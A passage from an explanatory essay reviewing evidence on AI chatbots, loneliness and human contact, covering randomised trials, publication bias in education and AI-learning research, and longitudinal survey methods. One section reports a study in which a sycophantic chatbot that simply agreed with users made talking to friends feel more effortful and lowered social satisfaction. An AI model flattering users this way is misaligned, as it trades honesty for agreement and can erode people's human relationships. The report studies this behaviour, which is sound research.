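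The peers had other advantages too. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that each pair met briefly in the laboratory before texting, which may have built some trust. A fellow student can also invite someone to a party. The researchers left the chat rooms open for an extra week, and 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the journal writers. About a third of the pairs exchanged contact details. Some of the benefit may therefore have come after day 15, when the researchers last measured loneliness.

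The setting probably favoured the peers. Li's team chose new students because they had just left their families and old friends, which puts them at risk of loneliness. But they were also surrounded by people their own age who wanted to make friends. The team could easily find willing partners for the peer group, and students in the other two groups could meet people without help. The students were also not very lonely to begin with, so a chatbot had less loneliness to reduce.

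For an 80-year-old who rarely leaves the house and has no friendly neighbour to talk to each day, however, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be an evening alone. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC Psychology that AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

The trial is fairly good evidence that a university with money to spend on lonely first-years should consider pairing them up before buying them a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence that chatbots harm students. Sam's users could see their friends as usual, and after two weeks they were no lonelier than the journal writers. If Sam had begun to replace human company, the effect was too small or too slow for the trial to detect.

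### How displacement would work

Displacement happens when someone spends less time with other people, or gets less help from them, because they use a chatbot instead. For example, a student who is stuck on an assignment would normally message a classmate, but she might ask a chatbot because it answers faster and she doesn't have to worry about bothering anyone. She and the classmate then don't end up complaining about the lecturer or arranging lunch. The following week he has a question of his own and feels less able to ask her. By the end of term they only nod to each other in the corridor. The same process could start if she tells the chatbot about a horrible day and no longer feels like ringing a friend.

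The loss of human contact is small at first. Suppose someone rings friends five times a week and a chatbot replaces one call in five. That is two lost calls in a two-week trial and about fifty in a year. In a fifteen-minute experiment, the researchers would miss even the first one, because the call would have taken place that evening, after the final questionnaire. They would record the user's better mood but not the lost call, or what the friend, who isn't in the study, loses by it.

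There is some evidence that chatbots can replace human contact. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities in 2024. Thirteen said that asking classmates for help now often involved AI. Friends passed on ChatGPT's answers or told them to ask it themselves. One student found a friend's help more comforting, but no longer worth the effort of asking. Another had never used generative AI but still received ChatGPT's code whenever she asked for a hint, so people can lose human help because others use AI.

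Seventeen interviews can't show how common this is. The interviewers also asked students directly whether AI had changed their social lives, which may have encouraged them to notice changes.

Many staff at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, similarly said they now ask Claude questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee said that 80–90% of their questions go to Claude, but they also ask far more questions than before. If someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks fifty in total, with 80–90% going to Claude, they still ask colleagues five to ten. The share of questions that goes to AI therefore exaggerates the loss of contact. About half of the staff said that collaboration in their teams had not changed.

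The best evidence on moods and personal problems comes from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic chatbot, which agreed with them, or a neutral one. They then thought about discussing it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26 SD) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (0.18 SD).

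These are people's expectations, and they may have phoned their friends anyway. In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to discuss personal topics with a chatbot twelve times over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent about as much time with other people. Both groups used a chatbot, so the difference is an effect of sycophancy, not of using AI in general. Lower satisfaction could be an early stage of withdrawal from friends, or it could lead to no change in behavior.

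There is less evidence that friendships later weaken. *Living with AI Companions* found that people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured both at the same follow-up, so people may have used chatbots more because spending less time with others left them more free time.

### Ways a chatbot could increase human contact

A chatbot could also lead to more human contact. A shy man might use one to rehearse asking a colleague to lunch until he feels able to do it. Li told Hepburn that AI might be more useful for supporting people's social skills than as a better companion.

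It is uncertain whether the practice carries over to conversation with people, partly because chatbots remove much of what makes conversation hard. One student Hou and colleagues interviewed said that with people she had to read their tone and judge whether they were in a hurry, while with ChatGPT she didn't even have to be polite. Rehearsal might help someone find the right words but not cope with an awkward silence. A short trial could easily miss a real benefit, since the shy man also needs time to find someone to invite.

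AI might also free up time for socialising. If an assistant cuts an hour's work to ten minutes, the user has fifty more minutes to spend with friends. This is more plausible for assistants than for companions, because confiding in a companion also takes time. Researchers could test the idea by taking the AI away. If it is right, people should then work longer and socialise less.

### Two weeks without AI

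Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from any device. The table gives the effects of the longer break compared with the shorter one, in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break |
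| --- | --- |
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 |
| Daily social interactions | +0.15 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (not significant) |

On a 100-point loneliness scale with an SD of 30, the first two effects would be about three and five points. The gap in daily interactions widened by 0.014 SD a day, or about 0.2 SD over two weeks. The gap in time spent socialising also grew. If chatbots had been displacing human contact, we would expect gradual growth as people slowly got back into the habit of asking each other for things. A two-day trial would probably have detected little of this growth.

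These results count against the idea that AI frees up time for friends. People without AI socialised more, and their working hours did not detectably rise. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.16 standard deviations on working time, so their hours could have risen slightly. People may also have got less done in the same hours.

Participants' explanations only partly support the idea that chatbots displace human contact. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes, while 9.2% credited free time or fewer distractions from their devices. Giving up any absorbing app for two weeks might therefore have produced some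 of the same benefit.

The break had no significant effect on people's emotional state. Li's students had roughly the opposite result, since chatting with Sam reduced their negative mood but not their loneliness. Mood and loneliness don't always improve together.

Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but their usual daily time on it made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time. If so, trials that introduce newcomers to a chatbot would underestimate its effect on established users. But the researchers could not randomly assign how long people had been using ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

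### How far to trust the result

The evidence for the main effect is modest. The p-value for loneliness during the break was 0.028, which implies a confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. The team had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, and a significant effect much smaller than planned is often an overestimate. They also departed from their registered plan by analysing all the survey waves together, although an analysis closer to the plan gave similar results.

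The rise from 0.10 to 0.16 SD after the break is not good evidence that the effect grew. The interval for the later figure runs from about −0.30 to −0.03 and overlaps heavily with the interval for the earlier figure. Fewer people also answered the later survey: 233 of the 306 in the two-week group (76%) and 209 of the 319 in the one-day group (66%).

Unequal attrition can make an effect appear where there is none. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71, so people in the one-day group had less reason to stay. If the busiest and most sociable of them stopped answering, the rest would look lonelier than the full group was. The whole follow-up effect would disappear if the missing third of the one-day group were about half an SD less lonely than those who answered, and the missing people in the two-week group were not unusual (0.34 × 0.48 ≈ 0.16). If the missing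 people in both groups were equally unusual, they would have to be about 1.5 SD less lonely to erase the effect, which is hard to believe. The researchers used statistical methods to allow for missing answers, but those methods assume that the collected data can explain who dropped out.

The sample also limits what the trial can show about AI companions. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which ruled out the people most attached to it. Of those who took part, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Someone who loses a work assistant can ask a colleague instead, but someone who loses a companion may have nobody to replace it and could become lonelier.

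OpenAI's mental health grant programme helped pay the participants but, according to the paper, the company had no role in the design or analysis. The result was unfavourable to chatbot companies.

### Why stopping is not the reverse of starting

Two weeks without AI may make people less lonely, but that drop equals the loneliness that using AI had caused only if people who stop go back to the lives they would have had if they had never used it. The invented figures below show how many conversations two people have with friends each week.

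| | Never used a companion | After two years of use | Two weeks after stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person whose friends drifted away | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Person who gained confidence | 4 | 7 | 7 |

When researchers ask existing users to stop, they compare the last two columns, so they would understate the harm to the first person and miss the benefit to the second. They would find that stopping gives the first person one extra conversation a week, although two years of use had taken away four. They would find no effect on the second person, because the confidence gained from the companion remained after the chats ended, although the companion had led to three extra conversations a week.

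A short break from AI can also make using it look more harmful than it is. Giving it up for two weeks is unusual, so people may talk to friends about it. They may also put off the tasks for which they would miss AI most, which they could not keep doing for a year.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the difference in loneliness between the groups did not shrink once everyone could use AI again, which suggests that the effects don't depend only on whether people have access at the time. At the follow-up, the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, by 0.18 SD each, although neither difference had been evident when the break ended. The two-week group may have kept some of their new habits. They reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the usage records that some participants shared did not show a significant difference. Alternatively,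 the follow-up results may be misleading because of who responded.

People who stop using AI on their own still have friends who use it. One student who had never used generative AI told Hou and colleagues that she couldn't escape it, because the help she got from friends came from ChatGPT.

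## Selective publication and studies run by developers: lessons from educational technology

Zhao and colleagues published a result unfavourable to OpenAI, which had helped to fund their experiment. But readers can't see the cases where a company or a university team gets an unwelcome result and never publishes it. Studies with striking or favourable results are more likely to be published, a pattern called publication bias. It can mislead people even if every published trial is well run, because the published trials are not typical of all the trials that took place. Education researchers have studied this problem for decades, in a field where small teams often test products that companies hope to sell.

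### How selection inflates an average

Suppose a chatbot reduces loneliness by 0.10 SD, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. Their estimates will differ by luck. The standard error, which is the typical size of that luck, is

√(2 ÷ 50) = 0.20 SD

An estimate is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 0.39 SD. Since the true effect is only 0.10 SD, a trial needs a lot of luck to get there, and about 7% of them will. If journals publish only those, the average published effect is

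0.10 + 0.20 × (0.137 ÷ 0.072) = 0.48 SD

The part in brackets is the average amount by which chance raised the estimates in the successful trials, measured in standard errors. It equals the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the area beyond the cutoff. Every published trial would show that the chatbot works, but their average estimate would be almost five times the true effect.

The published average would be 0.47 SD even if the chatbot had no effect, so its size is almost no evidence of whether the chatbot works. The number of unpublished trials would be much more informative.

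Larger trials need less luck to reach significance, so the same selection does less damage:

| People per group | Smallest significant benefit | Share of trials published | Published average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.39 SD | 7% | 0.48 SD |
| 200 | 0.20 SD | 17% | 0.25 SD |
| 500 | 0.12 SD | 35% | 0.17 SD |
| 2,000 | 0.06 SD | 89% | 0.11 SD |

Real journals do publish some null results. If they published every trial that found a significant benefit and one in five of the others, the average published effect for trials with 50 people per group would be 0.19 SD, still nearly double the true effect.

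Preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their plan before collecting data, lets readers look for registered trials whose results never appeared and check whether the outcome in the abstract is the one the researchers originally chose. The second check matters because a team can also choose which outcomes to report within a trial. If a chatbot with no effect is tested on five unrelated outcomes, there is a 12% chance that at least one will show a significant benefit, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome. But registering a trial doesn't force anyone to publish it. Removing publication bias entirely requires releasing every result, and then even the trials with 50 people per group would average 0.10 SD.

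### Small studies, published studies and home-made tests

In 2016, Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin compared 645 studies of school programmes. Studies with up to 100 pupils had an average effect of 0.38 SD, compared with 0.11 SD for the largest studies, as Slavin reports in HuffPost's *Experiments*. Cheung and Slavin also found that effects were roughly twice as large in published studies as in unpublished ones. In a separate review of 81 meta-analyses, published and unpublished effects differed by 0.18 SD, according to Miciak's *Differences Between Published and Unpublished Effect Sizes* (2017).

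Publication bias explains only part of the gap between the results of small and large studies. Slavin gives two other reasons, similar to those that make short and long studies of computer teaching hard to compare. Researchers can supervise a small study more closely, and they are more likely to measure its results with a test they wrote themselves.

Unpublished results are still part of the explanation. *Effects of Sample Size on Effect Size in Systematic Reviews in Education* (2021) explains that when a small study finds no effect, its researchers and journal editors tend to conclude that it was too small to be informative. A large study that finds no effect counts as evidence that the programme doesn't work, and its funder usually expects a report.

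The choice of test can affect the size of the measured effect even when nobody hides anything. Bakker, Cai and colleagues report in *Beyond small, medium, or large* that effects in Cheung and Slavin's collection were about twice as large on researcher-made tests as on independent tests. A later review, summarised by EdCentral, sorted 1,553 effects from 373 studies by who had made the test and how broad it was. Tests made by people with a stake in the programme gave larger effects even after the reviewers adjusted for study quality.

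A test that closely matches what pupils learned can be a good one. If a programme teaches fractions, a fractions test can accurately measure a real gain that a general maths exam would dilute. But it would be a mistake to report that gain as an improvement in maths overall. Researchers would make the same mistake with a companion if they showed that people felt "heard" by a chatbot and then claimed that they had become less lonely.

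These three explanations have different consequences for someone choosing a programme. If small studies show extra benefit because failed studies went unpublished, that extra benefit never existed. If it comes from a narrow test, it exists but covers less than it seems to. If it comes from close supervision, it is real, and a school could get it by paying for the same supervision.

### What happens when funders publish everything

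The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) in England and the National Center for Educational Evaluation and Regional Assistance (NCEE) in the US pay for large trials, hire independent evaluators and publish the results whatever they are. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) collected 141 of these trials, with more than 1.2 million pupils. The average effect was 0.06 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.08. A well-known synthesis of more than 800 education meta-analyses had found an average effect of 0.40 SD.

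Only 23% of the 141 trials found a significant benefit. Suppose every programme had the same true effect of 0.06 SD and every trial had typical precision. If the funders had published only the trials that found a significant benefit, the published average would have been about 0.19 SD, three times the true effect. This inflation would have occurred even though a typical trial had more than 2,000 pupils.

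Publication bias may account for only part of the difference between 0.40 and 0.06. The funders also required random assignment, independent tests and control groups that were doing something useful, all of which tend to produce smaller effects. The EEF's trials under ideal conditions had slightly larger effects than its trials under everyday ones, so delivery probably matters too. Nobody has measured exactly how much each factor contributes.

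Large, honestly reported trials did not always give a clear answer. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis judged 40% of the trials uninformative, meaning that the results fitted about equally well with a programme that worked and one that didn't. The average confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide. Most school trials randomise whole classes or schools, and pupils in the same class resemble each other, so 2,000 pupils give less information than 2,000 unrelated people would. Companion trials can usually avoid this problem by randomising individuals.

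### When the developer runs the study

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) looked at evaluations in the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of studies that have passed a quality check. It counted a study as the developer's if the developer had carried it out or paid for it. For the same programme, developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did, after adjustment for other study features.

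An earlier draft covered 96 independent studies and 73 by developers, according to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*. Only 18 programmes had both kinds of study, so the comparison within programmes is less secure than the total number of studies suggests. It is still the most useful part of the analysis, because without it companies could seem biased when they simply had better products.

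Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely to withhold disappointing results. Rebecca Wolf told The Hechinger Report that a company might call a failed trial a "pilot" and file it away. Researchers didn't always disclose their funding, and she often had to ask them who had paid for a study.

Developers can also make choices within a trial that favour their product. Timothy Shanahan, a reading researcher, described a study that dropped struggling pupils from the treated group if they did not finish the programme, but kept similar pupils in the control group. If 5 of 50 treated pupils score 1.5 SD below average and the researchers exclude them, the remaining 45 will average 0.17 SD higher than the full group, so a programme that teaches nothing will appear to work. A companion trial that analysed only the people who kept chatting would have the same flaw.

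This can happen without fraud. Wolf thinks developers believe in their products and want a study that shows those products at their best. An independent team can be just as attached to a theory, but it usually has less control over whether the report comes out.

### ChatGPT and learning

Many of these problems have recurred within about three years in research on generative AI in schools and universities. The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026) counts 39 meta-analyses, all of which found substantial benefits.

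One of the most prominent, published by Wang and Fan in a Nature group journal in May 2025, pooled 51 studies of ChatGPT and estimated that it improved learning performance by 0.867 SD. For comparison, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis cite about 0.23 SD for a child's reading gain between fifth and sixth grade. Many of the ChatGPT studies tested older students on other subjects, but an effect worth nearly four years of reading progress should have made readers suspicious.

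*Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* reported numerous mistakes in how Wang and Fan had extracted data from the original studies. The editor retracted Wang and Fan's article almost a year after its publication, and the *Retraction Note* said that discrepancies had undermined confidence in the analysis. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, by another team, took the effects as Wang and Fan had reported them and corrected for selective publication. The effects shrank greatly, and the evidence for a benefit disappeared.

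In the largest reanalysis, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues gathered 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses across the whole field. Adjusting for publication bias reduced the average effect to 0.196 SD, about a third of the unadjusted figure. At that size, the average student with AI would score at roughly the 58th percentile of the control group, rather than the 72nd. The average effect probably lies between 0.000 and 0.323 SD (95% credible interval).

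Effects vary widely around that average. Bartoš and colleagues predict that the effect in a new study could lie between −1.521 and 1.908 SD. If effects follow a bell curve, about four in ten would be negative. The average of 0.196 is therefore of very little help to a teacher deciding whether to use ChatGPT in one course.

Some of the variation comes from combining results that aren't comparable. Patrick O'Neill, the community college professor who carried out the audit, examined 14 of the 39 meta-analyses. In one of the underlying studies, one group of nursing students had three hours a week with an instructor using AI, while the comparison group had no study sessions. *Color Me Confounded*, by Lawson and colleagues, examined two meta-analyses of ChatGPT and found that the treated and control groups often received different teaching.

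*Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance* (2025) reports a gain of 1.426 standard deviations where teachers supported students' use of the AI and 0.077 where they didn't. If the control students lacked similar support, much of the larger gain may be due to the teachers rather than the AI. Correcting for unpublished studies would not fix this, because the comparisons could be unfair even if every study were published.

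O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits, so selection can begin before anyone has run a study. His preliminary meta-analysis of 44 well-designed experiments found effects that range from very helpful to very harmful and average about zero. Susanna Loeb's team at Stanford collected almost 900 studies and judged only 20 good enough for a summary of the evidence, although it has since found 32 more.

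Results from narrower reviews are mixed. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, found weak evidence against publication bias and an adjusted effect of 0.50 SD, but its credible interval, from 0.00 to 0.72, is too wide to support a firm conclusion. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found no sign of publication bias in studies of programming, but its estimate of the learning effect was small. The estimate stayed between 0.06 and 0.21 SD when the researchers left out one study at a time.

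### Why the statistical checks disagree

*ChatGPT's impact on student learning outcomes* (Wu et al., 2026) pooled 35 experiments, estimated an effect of 0.670 SD and found no significant publication bias. Bartoš and colleagues found severe bias across the wider literature. The two analyses disagree partly because they covered different studies, but tests for publication bias are also unreliable.

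Most checks for selective publication begin with a funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect, with small ones scattered evenly on both sides. If small studies with poor results are missing, one side of the plot will have fewer points. Egger's test measures this asymmetry, while trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing and adds estimated results for them.

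Egger's test and trim-and-fill can disagree about the same data. In *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025), Egger's test gave strong evidence of funnel-plot asymmetry for two of three groups of outcomes, but trim-and-fill estimated that no studies were missing from any of the three.

A lopsided funnel plot doesn't prove publication bias either. It will look the same if small studies have larger effects because researchers supervise them more closely. Liu, Zuo and Lu (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Students' Academic Achievement*, found the largest effects in samples of 21 to 40 people, which could reflect unpublished failures, closer supervision or both. Larger effects also automatically look less precise because the formula for a standard error includes the effect itself, as Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues mention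 in their work on learning lost during the pandemic. With 50 people per group, the standard error is 0.200 SD for an effect of zero and about 0.212 SD for an effect of 1 SD.

The 2025 meta-analysis also relied on a "fail-safe N", the number of unpublished null results needed to overturn its finding. It was 4,583 for one group of outcomes, but a fail-safe N can be large even when there is no real effect. Suppose 1,600 teams test something useless and journals publish only the 40 or so significant benefits that arise by luck. The fail-safe N for those 40 would be about 3,200, twice the number of studies actually hidden. It is so high because the calculation assumes that hidden studies average exactly zero, whereas the studies left after the lucky ones are published average below zero.

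Selection models correct for selective publication more directly. The researcher assumes that a non-significant result is, say, a quarter as likely to be published as a significant one, and gives the published non-significant results more weight to compensate. The data can help to estimate that ratio if there are many studies, but with only a few, the answer depends largely on the assumption. If the true effects also vary widely, it is hard to tell whether the missing studies went unpublished or were never done.

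*Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* describes choosing a correction for publication bias as a "Catch-22", because the right method depends on how much bias there is, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. The paper instead averages over many models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better, and estimates that more than half of psychology's meta-analyses notably exaggerate the size of the effect. Averaging handles the uncertainty better than choosing one method, but it can't recover information that the studies don't contain.

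*Footprint of publication selection bias on meta‐analyses in medicine* (2024) applies the same approach to several fields. The first three rows below are medians across many meta-analyses, and the last is Bartoš and colleagues' average.

| Field | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Share remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology | 0.37 SD | 0.26 SD | 70% |
| Medicine | 0.24 SD | 0.13 SD | 54% |
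| Economics | 0.20 SD | 0.07 SD | 35% |
| AI and learning | about 0.6 SD | 0.196 SD | 33% |

### How far companion research has the same problem

Publication bias does not seriously threaten the finding that a caring chatbot relieves loneliness straight after a chat. In De Freitas and colleagues' larger experiment, with about 460 people per group, the companion's advantage over the limited bot was 0.50 SD, with a standard error of about 0.07. If there were no real effect, picking the best result from a few dozen attempts would not produce an estimate seven standard errors from zero.

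Selective publication is more likely to distort claims about months of use, because any lasting effect is likely to be smaller and long trials with many participants are expensive. If a companion's true effect were to reduce loneliness by 0.10 SD, and journals published only statistically significant benefits from trials the size of Guingrich and Graziano's, the average published reduction would be about 0.39 SD.

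Guingrich and Graziano, Kirk and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all published null results, so such results can get into print. But each paper also reported a more striking finding, such as the signs of dependency in Kirk and colleagues' study. A month-long trial that found nothing of interest on any measure would be harder to publish, and the researchers might not submit it.

Those companion trials can't support a formal test for publication bias. There are fewer than ten, the usual minimum for testing a funnel plot, and their control groups have little in common, so even a perfectly symmetrical plot would be weak evidence against bias.

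The meta-analysis of chatbots for university students' mental health is better suited to correction for publication bias, because it pools trials of broadly similar products. Its 0.41 SD benefit for depression would shrink to about 0.29 SD if publication bias were as strong as in the average psychology meta-analysis, and to about 0.14 SD if it were as strong as in research on AI and learning. These figures show how much publication bias could matter, but they are no substitute for a correction based on the trials themselves. They also don't account for the weak control groups, which could inflate the benefit further.

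In a checklist for digital-health meta-analyses, Brini and Leung (2026) recommend that reviewers register their own methods in advance. Otherwise a reviewer can choose which trials, outcomes and corrections to include after seeing how each choice changes the average. Registering trials helps in the same way, and it lets readers see that Zhao and colleagues departed from their plan.

Developers also take part in research on AI companions. OpenAI researchers, for example, co-authored the trial by Fang and colleagues. That is a reason to scrutinize the result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong, and the 1.7 ratio from education may not apply to companions. To estimate a developer effect for companions, researchers would need several products that both the company and an independent team had tested in similar ways. No two of the companion trials described so far form such a pair.

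Unlike textbook publishers, companies also hold the records of how people use their products. Academic teams have had to rely on participants' screenshots and browser extensions, while a company can look back over years of conversations without recruiting anyone. It can also run an analysis before deciding whether to publish it, so outsiders wouldn't know that an unpublished study existed. A company could reduce this problem by registering the question and the outcome it will measure before opening the data, and by committing to publish on a fixed date.

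In NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Ben Williamson warns that technology companies may become the main source of trusted evidence on AI in education, partly because academics have produced so much poor work. Google is already running randomised trials of AI tutors, and OpenAI has built tools to measure learning. Company trials could well be larger and better than the academic ones they replace, but the risk is that there will be no independent trials to compare them with.

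### When the striking result is a harm

Journals and newspapers are also interested in unfavourable results, such as a finding that chatbots make people lonelier. An academic with no product to sell may find such a result easier to publish than a small benefit. The table shows what would happen if 1,000 teams each ran a trial with 50 people per group.

| True effect on loneliness | Trials with a significant benefit | Their average | Trials with a significant harm | Their average |
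| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit of 0.10 SD | 72 | 0.48 SD | 7 | 0.46 SD |
| None | 25 | 0.47 SD | 25 | 0.47 SD |
| Harm of 0.10 SD | 7 | 0.46 SD | 72 | 0.48 SD |

In the middle row, a meta-analysis of all the significant results would correctly find an average of zero. But every published study would report an effect of around half an SD, so the technology would seem to greatly help some groups and badly harm others. Researchers might spend years looking for the traits that distinguish these groups. Selection in both directions could explain some of the huge variation in studies of AI and learning, although differences between the studies must explain much of it.

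In the top row, seven teams find serious harm from a chatbot that helps on average. Newspapers that reported only those seven would frighten people away from a mildly useful product. Companies that advertised only the 72 would promise relief several times larger than users would get.

Zhao and colleagues' finding that two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD is the kind of result that selective publication can exaggerate, because it is small, newsworthy and only just significant. If the true reduction were 0.05 SD, about one in five trials as precise as theirs would reach significance, and those trials would report an average reduction of 0.11 SD, close to what they found. This doesn't show that the effect is exaggerated, because a true reduction of 0.10 SD would also fit their result. A second trial of the same size, with a commitment to publish whatever it found, would help distinguish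 between these possibilities, but doing so reliably would require a trial several times larger.

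## What long surveys and heavy-use data can show

The break from AI in Zhao and colleagues' study lasted two weeks. The longest studies of companions cover a year or more, but their participants choose how much to use a chatbot. Several of these studies have found that heavier or more personal use is associated with feeling worse. The chatbot may make people feel worse, people who already feel worse may use it more, or something else may cause both.

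### Four surveys in a year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. Each time, they asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, including for regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. They measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the same four months, and with a broader measure of social connection that is more stable over time.

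According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, between 26% and 30% of participants in any one survey reported using chatbots socially. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. With the broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

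Of the 2,149 participants, 979 answered all four surveys, 466 answered three, and 704 answered one or two. Those who answered only once can't contribute to a comparison over time. Nobody knows whether the people who dropped out were doing well or badly, and the same is true of the Character.AI users who did not answer a year later.

### Predicting each from the other

If lonely people turn to chatbots, use and loneliness will go together even if chatbots have no effect on anyone. This is reverse causation: the supposed effect is really the cause. When researchers have surveyed the same people several times, they can try to separate the two directions with a cross-lagged model, which predicts each measure from the earlier values of both:

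later loneliness = a + b × earlier loneliness + c × earlier chatbot use + error

later chatbot use = d + e × earlier chatbot use + f × earlier loneliness + error

In the first equation, b reflects how much loneliness persists from one survey to the next. The coefficient c is the extra loneliness that goes with earlier use, among people who started out equally lonely. If c is 2 points for each weekly chat, someone who chats three more times a week than an equally lonely neighbour should be 6 points lonelier at the next survey. In the second equation, f is the link from earlier loneliness to later use. With the single question, Folk and Dunn found positive links in both directions.

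The equations above compare people with each other, so lasting differences between them can distort c. A shy person may use chatbots more than an outgoing one and also be slower to make friends. Researchers can instead compare each person with their own average:

later loneliness − usual loneliness = b × (earlier loneliness − usual loneliness) + c × (earlier use − usual use) + error

The two comparisons can give opposite answers, as these invented figures show.

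| | Chats per week | Loneliness four months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shy person, when chatting less than usual | 4 | 62 |
| Shy person, when chatting more than usual | 6 | 58 |
| Outgoing person, when chatting less than usual | 0 | 32 |
| Outgoing person, when chatting more than usual | 2 | 28 |

The shy person and the outgoing person are each four points less lonely after a period of chatting more than usual, which surveying them only once could not have shown. Comparing the two makes the chatbot look harmful, because on average the shy person chats four more times a week and is 30 points lonelier.

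Folk and Dunn describe increases in use that came before increases in isolation. If those changes happened within the same person, shyness and other lasting traits can't explain them, but a change in the person's life still could.

### A bereavement between surveys

A confounder is something that affects both chatbot use and loneliness and so creates a link between them. Bereavement, for example, could increase both even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness.

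Suppose 1,000 people all score 40 out of 100 for loneliness in a June survey. A hundred of them lost a spouse or parent in May. They are not yet lonelier than the others because relatives are staying with them and neighbours visit often. But they sleep badly, and 60% have begun talking to a chatbot at night, compared with 25% of the other 900. By October the relatives have gone home, and the bereaved average 60 while everyone else is still at 40.

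| | Bereaved | Not bereaved | Average loneliness in October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot users | 60 people | 225 people | 44.2 |
| Non-users | 40 people | 675 people | 41.1 |

The users are now about three points lonelier than the non-users, although both groups scored the same in June and the chatbot had no effect. A cross-lagged model would attribute the difference to the chatbot. Comparing people with their own averages would not help either, because bereavement raised both their use and their loneliness above their usual levels.

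The size of the false gap comes from a simple formula:

false gap = (share of users affected − share of non-users affected) × effect of the event

Here that is (0.21 − 0.06) × 20, or about 3 points. On a scale with an SD of 30, this is 0.10 SD, as large as the effect Zhao and colleagues found during a two-week break.

If researchers know who was bereaved, they can compare bereaved users with bereaved non-users. Both groups average 60, so the false gap disappears. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, such as moving house, a breakup, a new relationship or becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that such events were not followed by an increase in chatbot use, which counts against this explanation for those events. But someone who starts chatting the week after a breakup may already be a heavy user by the next survey, and then there would be no further increase to find.

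Other causes are harder to list. A friendship can cool over half a year, and depression often has no clear starting date. Either could lead someone to a chatbot before their answers about loneliness fully reflect it.

### Why the two measures may disagree

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the different results by saying that social connection is part of a fairly stable self-image. She would not expect chatbots to reshape it in a few months, while a feeling of isolation can change more easily. That is plausible, but a breakup tended to lower the broader measure four months later, so it can change in that time. If chatbot use also lowers it, the effect is probably smaller than a breakup's.

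Measurement error could also produce this pattern. An answer to a single question is noisy, because it depends partly on how someone feels that day or reads the wording. When researchers adjust for a noisy measure of earlier loneliness, they remove only part of the real difference between users and non-users, and the rest looks like an effect of the chatbot.

For example, suppose true loneliness does not change between surveys and correlates at 0.3 with chatbot use, but the chatbot has no effect. If 60% of the variation in answers to the single question reflects true loneliness and the rest is noise, the first equation will still show people becoming 0.10 SD lonelier for each SD of extra use. With a longer questionnaire in which 90% of the variation reflects true loneliness, the false effect shrinks to 0.03 SD, which researchers could easily miss. They would then find an effect with the single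 question but not with the broader measure, as Folk and Dunn did.

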